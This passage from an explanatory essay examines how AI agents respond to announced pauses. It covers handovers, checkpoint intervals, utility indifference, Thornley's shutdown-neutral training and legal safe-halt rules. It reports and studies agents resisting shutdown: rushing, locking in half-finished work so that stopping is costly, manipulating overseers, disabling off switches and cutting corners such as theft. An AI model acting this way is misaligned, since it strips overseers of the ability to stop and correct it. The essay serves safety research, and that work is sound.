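| Cancels the scheduled deletion and mentions it in the note | Lower: nothing irreversible happens while the agent is paused |
| Points the website at the half-filled database | Higher: the website is down all night |
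| Deletes the old tables it has copied | Higher: nobody can return to the old database |

The loss has to include the effort of undoing the work as well as the harm from pausing it. Otherwise, the last row would look harmless on a night when the website happened to keep running.

The test doesn't detect rushing. If the agent skips checking its work and finishes at 4:58, stopping it at five interrupts nothing, even though the new database may be full of errors. The manager has to check separately whether the work is as good as it would have been without the deadline.

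Finishing quickly can also be the safest thing to do. Suppose that at 4:50 the agent is halfway through switching the website to a complete and tested database, and the website is offline. Finishing takes six minutes, and switching back takes fifteen. Stopping midway would leave the website down until morning, so the agent should finish. An observer who saw only the hurry might mistake this handover for an attempt to beat the pause.

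Now suppose the agent has not begun the switch by 4:50, and the whole switch takes twelve minutes. Starting it would leave the website offline at five, so the agent should wait until morning. Whether the same commands count as a handover or as lock-in depends on the state of the work.

An agent could exploit this by starting the switch at 4:45 every day, so that finishing was always the safest course by the time anybody looked. The test therefore has to cover the decision to start as well as the decision to finish. If an agent is more often in the middle of a step that can't be safely interrupted on days with an announced pause than on other days, that is evidence of lock-in. If the agent can't finish in time, it can ask for five more minutes, provided that refusing leaves the manager no worse off than if the agent had never asked.

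The 2019 US order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX made a similar allowance. It took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing", though they could not begin another flight.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) turns records of agents' work into tests of how an agent responds to shutdown. Researchers could run the handover test the same way, by adding a twenty-minute warning of a pause to a record and then measuring how long another agent needs to resume the job.

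### Why an agent may not want to make stopping cheap

A reward for finished work can discourage handovers. With a halting loss of 0.2, the agent in the earlier lock-in example finished its task 20% of the time, because the operator stopped it whenever the harm from continuing was greater than that loss. If a good handover reduces the halting loss to 0.05, the operator's average loss falls from 0.18 to about 0.05, but the agent finishes only 5% of the time, because the operator now stops it whenever the harm is greater than 0.05.

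This disincentive disappears when the pause comes at a fixed time, whatever state the work is in. But the agent then gains nothing from the handover unless its reward depends on what happens afterwards. One remedy is to give the agent some of the credit when somebody else finishes the job. Another is to grade the state in which it leaves the work, which requires somebody to check that its notes are accurate.

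### How often to save

An agent can do part of a handover long before anybody announces a stop, by *checkpointing*, which means periodically saving enough of a program's state for it to restart from the last save. Saving takes time, so an agent can save too often as well as too rarely.

In 1974, John Young published a simple approximation for the best interval:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between stops)

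If a save takes one minute and a stop comes every 200 minutes on average, an agent loses the least time by saving every √(2 × 1 × 200) = 20 minutes. It then spends about 5% of its time saving. A stop falls, on average, halfway between two saves, so it destroys about 10 minutes of work, which is 5% of 200. The total loss is 10%. Saving every 5 minutes would raise the loss to about 21%, and saving every hour would raise it to about 17%. Small errors in the interval matter little, since intervals of 10 and 40 minutes both give a loss of 12.5%.

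The formula assumes that stops come at random and that saving is quick compared with the time between them. If every stop is announced, the agent can save once, just before it happens. It then spends one minute in every 200 on saving, instead of one in every 20. If the manager announces only half of the stops, the unannounced ones come every 400 minutes on average, so the agent should save about every 28 minutes and also just before each announced stop.

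Checkpointing preserves the agent's progress but doesn't protect the systems the agent is changing. If the website is half-moved when the agent saves, the agent can resume from that point in the morning, but customers still can't use the website overnight. Engineers need to place saves between steps that can't be safely interrupted, or save the database and the website's settings together with the agent's state.

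Regular saves also weaken the incentive to hurry, as long as the training system scores the job after the agent resumes it.

### Making the agent indifferent to the stop

Two designs from research on building agents that allow shutdown might also affect how an agent prepares for a known stop. The older one is *utility indifference*, which Thornley and colleagues describe as adding a correcting term to the agent's goal to keep the expected value of being shut down equal to the expected value of continuing. It grew out of Armstrong's work on compensating an agent for interruptions. According to Orseau and Armstrong, Soares and colleagues used the same idea in 2015 to make a large class of agents indifferent to later changes to their goals.

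Like the compensatory rewards described earlier, indifference should prevent both rushing and lock-in, because the agent loses nothing by being stopped.

An indifferent agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so, as Thornley and colleagues point out, it has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. If the migration happened to break the command that pauses the agent, the agent would have no reason to repair it. It would also have no reason to write a note for the morning shift, because it plans as if it will still be running then.

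An agent that is indifferent to being shut down can waste the time it has left. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, notes that indifferent agents make long-term investments even when they are very likely to be shut down before the investments pay off. For example, a coding agent told at 4:40 that it will be shut down for good at 5:00 might spend its last twenty minutes building a tool to speed up next month's work.

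### Making the agent neutral about how long it runs

Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's life, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent can prefer a good eight-hour run to a bad eight-hour run, but it has no preference between an eight-hour run and a nine-hour one, however good either is. Thornley defines having no preference as choosing at random.

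The training method, which earlier experiments used on gridworlds, divides the agent's reward by the most it could have earned in a run of that length. It then multiplies the result by λ raised to the power

a − (i − 1)/k

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen that length, i is the number of the current attempt and k is the number of lengths available. Suppose that λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in its first two attempts. In the third, choosing long again multiplies its reward by 0.9, while choosing short multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate and has to choose at random.

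Cullen and colleagues tested agents on boards they had not seen before and measured neutrality as how randomly the agents chose a run length. A score of 0 means always choosing the same length and, with two lengths, a score of 1 means choosing each half the time. Ordinary agents scored 0, while agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 with PPO and 0.77 with A2C. A language model with about three billion parameters scored 0.97 on written versions of the same problem. In 1,000 answers, the trained model chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times, while an ordinarily trained model chose the long run every time.

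The researchers also gave the language models 100 situations in which they could earn a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer, at the expense of oversight. The ordinary model did so in 91% of them and the neutral one in 47%. The drop is large, but 47% is close to chance, and in Thornley's theory a neutral agent should never give anything up to affect when it is shut down. The neutral model may have learned to choose at random between options that look like a long run and a short one, rather than to leave the overseer alone.

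The theory needs a further step to get from random choice to accepting shutdown, because an agent usually can't choose how long it runs and can only make some lengths more likely. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference between them, just as a customer who likes all the ice creams equally won't bribe the seller to rig a prize wheel. Suppose an agent can make one paperclip now, with a 10% chance of staying on and making two more, or skip the first paperclip to raise that chance to 90%. It averages 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 1.8 if it resists. But a neutral agent compares runs of the same length, and resisting gives it 0 paperclips instead of 1 in a short run and 2 instead of 3 in a long run, so it allows shutdown.

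This argument also applies to lock-in that requires the agent to give something up. Sacrificing 0.1 of its reward to make the manager hesitate leaves the agent 0.1 worse off in a run of any length. But if the agent gives up nothing by locking in its work, neutrality doesn't rule it out. Thornley's example is an agent that builds a paperclip factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. He recommends several independent ways to shut an agent down. That works when an agent accidentally blocks a button, but it doesn't help the manager if the website is half-moved, since every button would leave the website offline.

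An agent might also set up its resistance in advance to take effect only if events turn out well. In another of Thornley's examples, this raises the agent's average earnings in long runs from $2.50 to $3.33, because more of the long runs are now lucky ones, while average earnings in short runs stay at $2. A neutral agent would therefore do this if it were free, but not if it cost $1.

### Does a neutral agent plan around a known stop?

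An agent that knows when it will be stopped can still rush, because it tries to get the best result in the time it has. Cullen and colleagues show their gridworld agents how many steps remain and reward them for the best result within that time. In Thornley's example, a robot that collects rubbish is certain to be shut down at step 5. If it crosses a road between passing cars, it has an even chance of being hit and earning nothing and an even chance of earning 1 at each of the four steps before the shutdown, for an average of 2. If it waits one step for the road to clear, it earns 3, so it waits.

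If the robot instead knows that it will be shut down at step 2, waiting earns it nothing and crossing earns 0.5 on average, so it runs between the cars.

An announcement that is very reliable but not certain has a different effect. A neutral agent, as Thornley defines it for uncertain situations, ignores how likely each length is and adds up what it would get in each possible length. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 99% chance of shutdown at step 2 and a 1% chance of shutdown at step 5. An agent that maximised its average reward would cross, because crossing averages 0.515 and waiting averages 0.03. If a neutral robot gives both lengths equal weight, crossing scores 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it waits, although it will almost certainly be shut down before it has earned anything.

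Designers can choose those weights during training to make the agent act as if any given length were more or less likely. But the weights don't change when the manager makes an announcement. An agent trained with most of the weight on long runs will keep working carefully and prepare little for five o'clock, while one trained with most of the weight on short runs will hurry on ordinary afternoons. The announcement can affect the agent's choice through its expectations about time only if it rules a length out completely. But Thornley argues that competent agents should be wary of treating a length as impossible, because no later evidence could change their minds.

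Unlike indifference, neutrality allows for handovers. Designers could train the agent to prefer, among runs that end at five, those that leave the database safe and the notes complete. They would have to add this preference because it doesn't follow from the theory.

They would also have to teach it not to cut corners, because the prospect of being stopped won't deter it. In one of Thornley's cases, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or $2 by stealing, and stealing makes it 99% likely to be shut down before it can earn another $100. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether the run is short or long. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft. That may be reasonable for a small theft, but it is less reassuring if the agent has deleted a database.

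### What the law means by a safe halt

The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure, so that they can "come to a halt in a safe state". Perez points out that such requirements rarely define a safe state or specify who may order a stop. He surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found seven with binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve or when work may resume.

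Older safety rules are more specific. US occupational safety law lets courts halt work at a dangerous workplace but allows the people needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner" to stay. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first.

A company could give a manager two ways to stop an agent. An orderly stop would tell the agent to finish or reverse its current step, save its state and cancel anything it had scheduled. An immediate stop would cut off the agent's access to the company's systems. The orderly stop would need a time limit, because otherwise the agent would in effect decide when to stop. After, say, fifteen minutes, the software running the agent would pause it even if it hadn't finished.

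Perez notes that a language model only produces requests, which a conventional program carries out. That program can also do part of the handover. Even if the model hasn't prepared, the program can save the agent's state, list its scheduled tasks and refuse to start a twelve-minute step ten minutes before a pause.

Another proposal builds the time limit into the agent's goal. Thornley and colleagues describe a *shutdown timer*, which makes an agent prefer to shut down after a set period. They doubt that any period would be both long enough for useful work and short enough for safety. A timer would also give the agent a deadline, and so a reason to hurry, unless its goal included leaving its work in a good state.

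### Should the manager tell the agent?

The case for telling the agent about a stop is that it can then prepare. It can avoid starting steps that it can't finish, cancel scheduled commands, and save once instead of every twenty minutes. If the stop is far enough away, knowing the time can also remove a reason to rush, as it did for the agent that knew it had twenty steps. Secrecy may not work for long, since an agent can learn the pattern if people pause it at five every day.

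Telling the agent also gives it time to do harm. An agent whose score is final at five has a reason to cut corners if it knows the careful route would take longer. An agent with an incentive to keep running can use the notice to disable its off switch, as Turner and colleagues' gridworld agent did after its warning light came on. The notice may be false. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. A stranger could similarly announce a stop to make an agent hurry, so the agent needs a way to check who sent the notice.

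Giving notice as late as possible limits the agent's time to rush or lock in work, but it may not leave enough time for a safe stop. If the longest step that can't be safely interrupted takes twelve minutes, the agent needs more than twelve minutes' notice or a rule against starting that step without permission. With a day's notice, it can do that step well before the stop.

On balance, the manager should tell an agent about a planned pause if it will resume its work afterwards and be scored on the finished job, because it then has little to gain by hurrying. If its score becomes final when the pause begins at five, announcing the pause may do more harm than good, and changing the scoring is the better remedy. She should also say what she wants to find in the morning. She could write, "I'm pausing you at five, and you'll resume at nine. The pause takes priority over finishing the migration.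 Don't skip any tests, and leave the website running."
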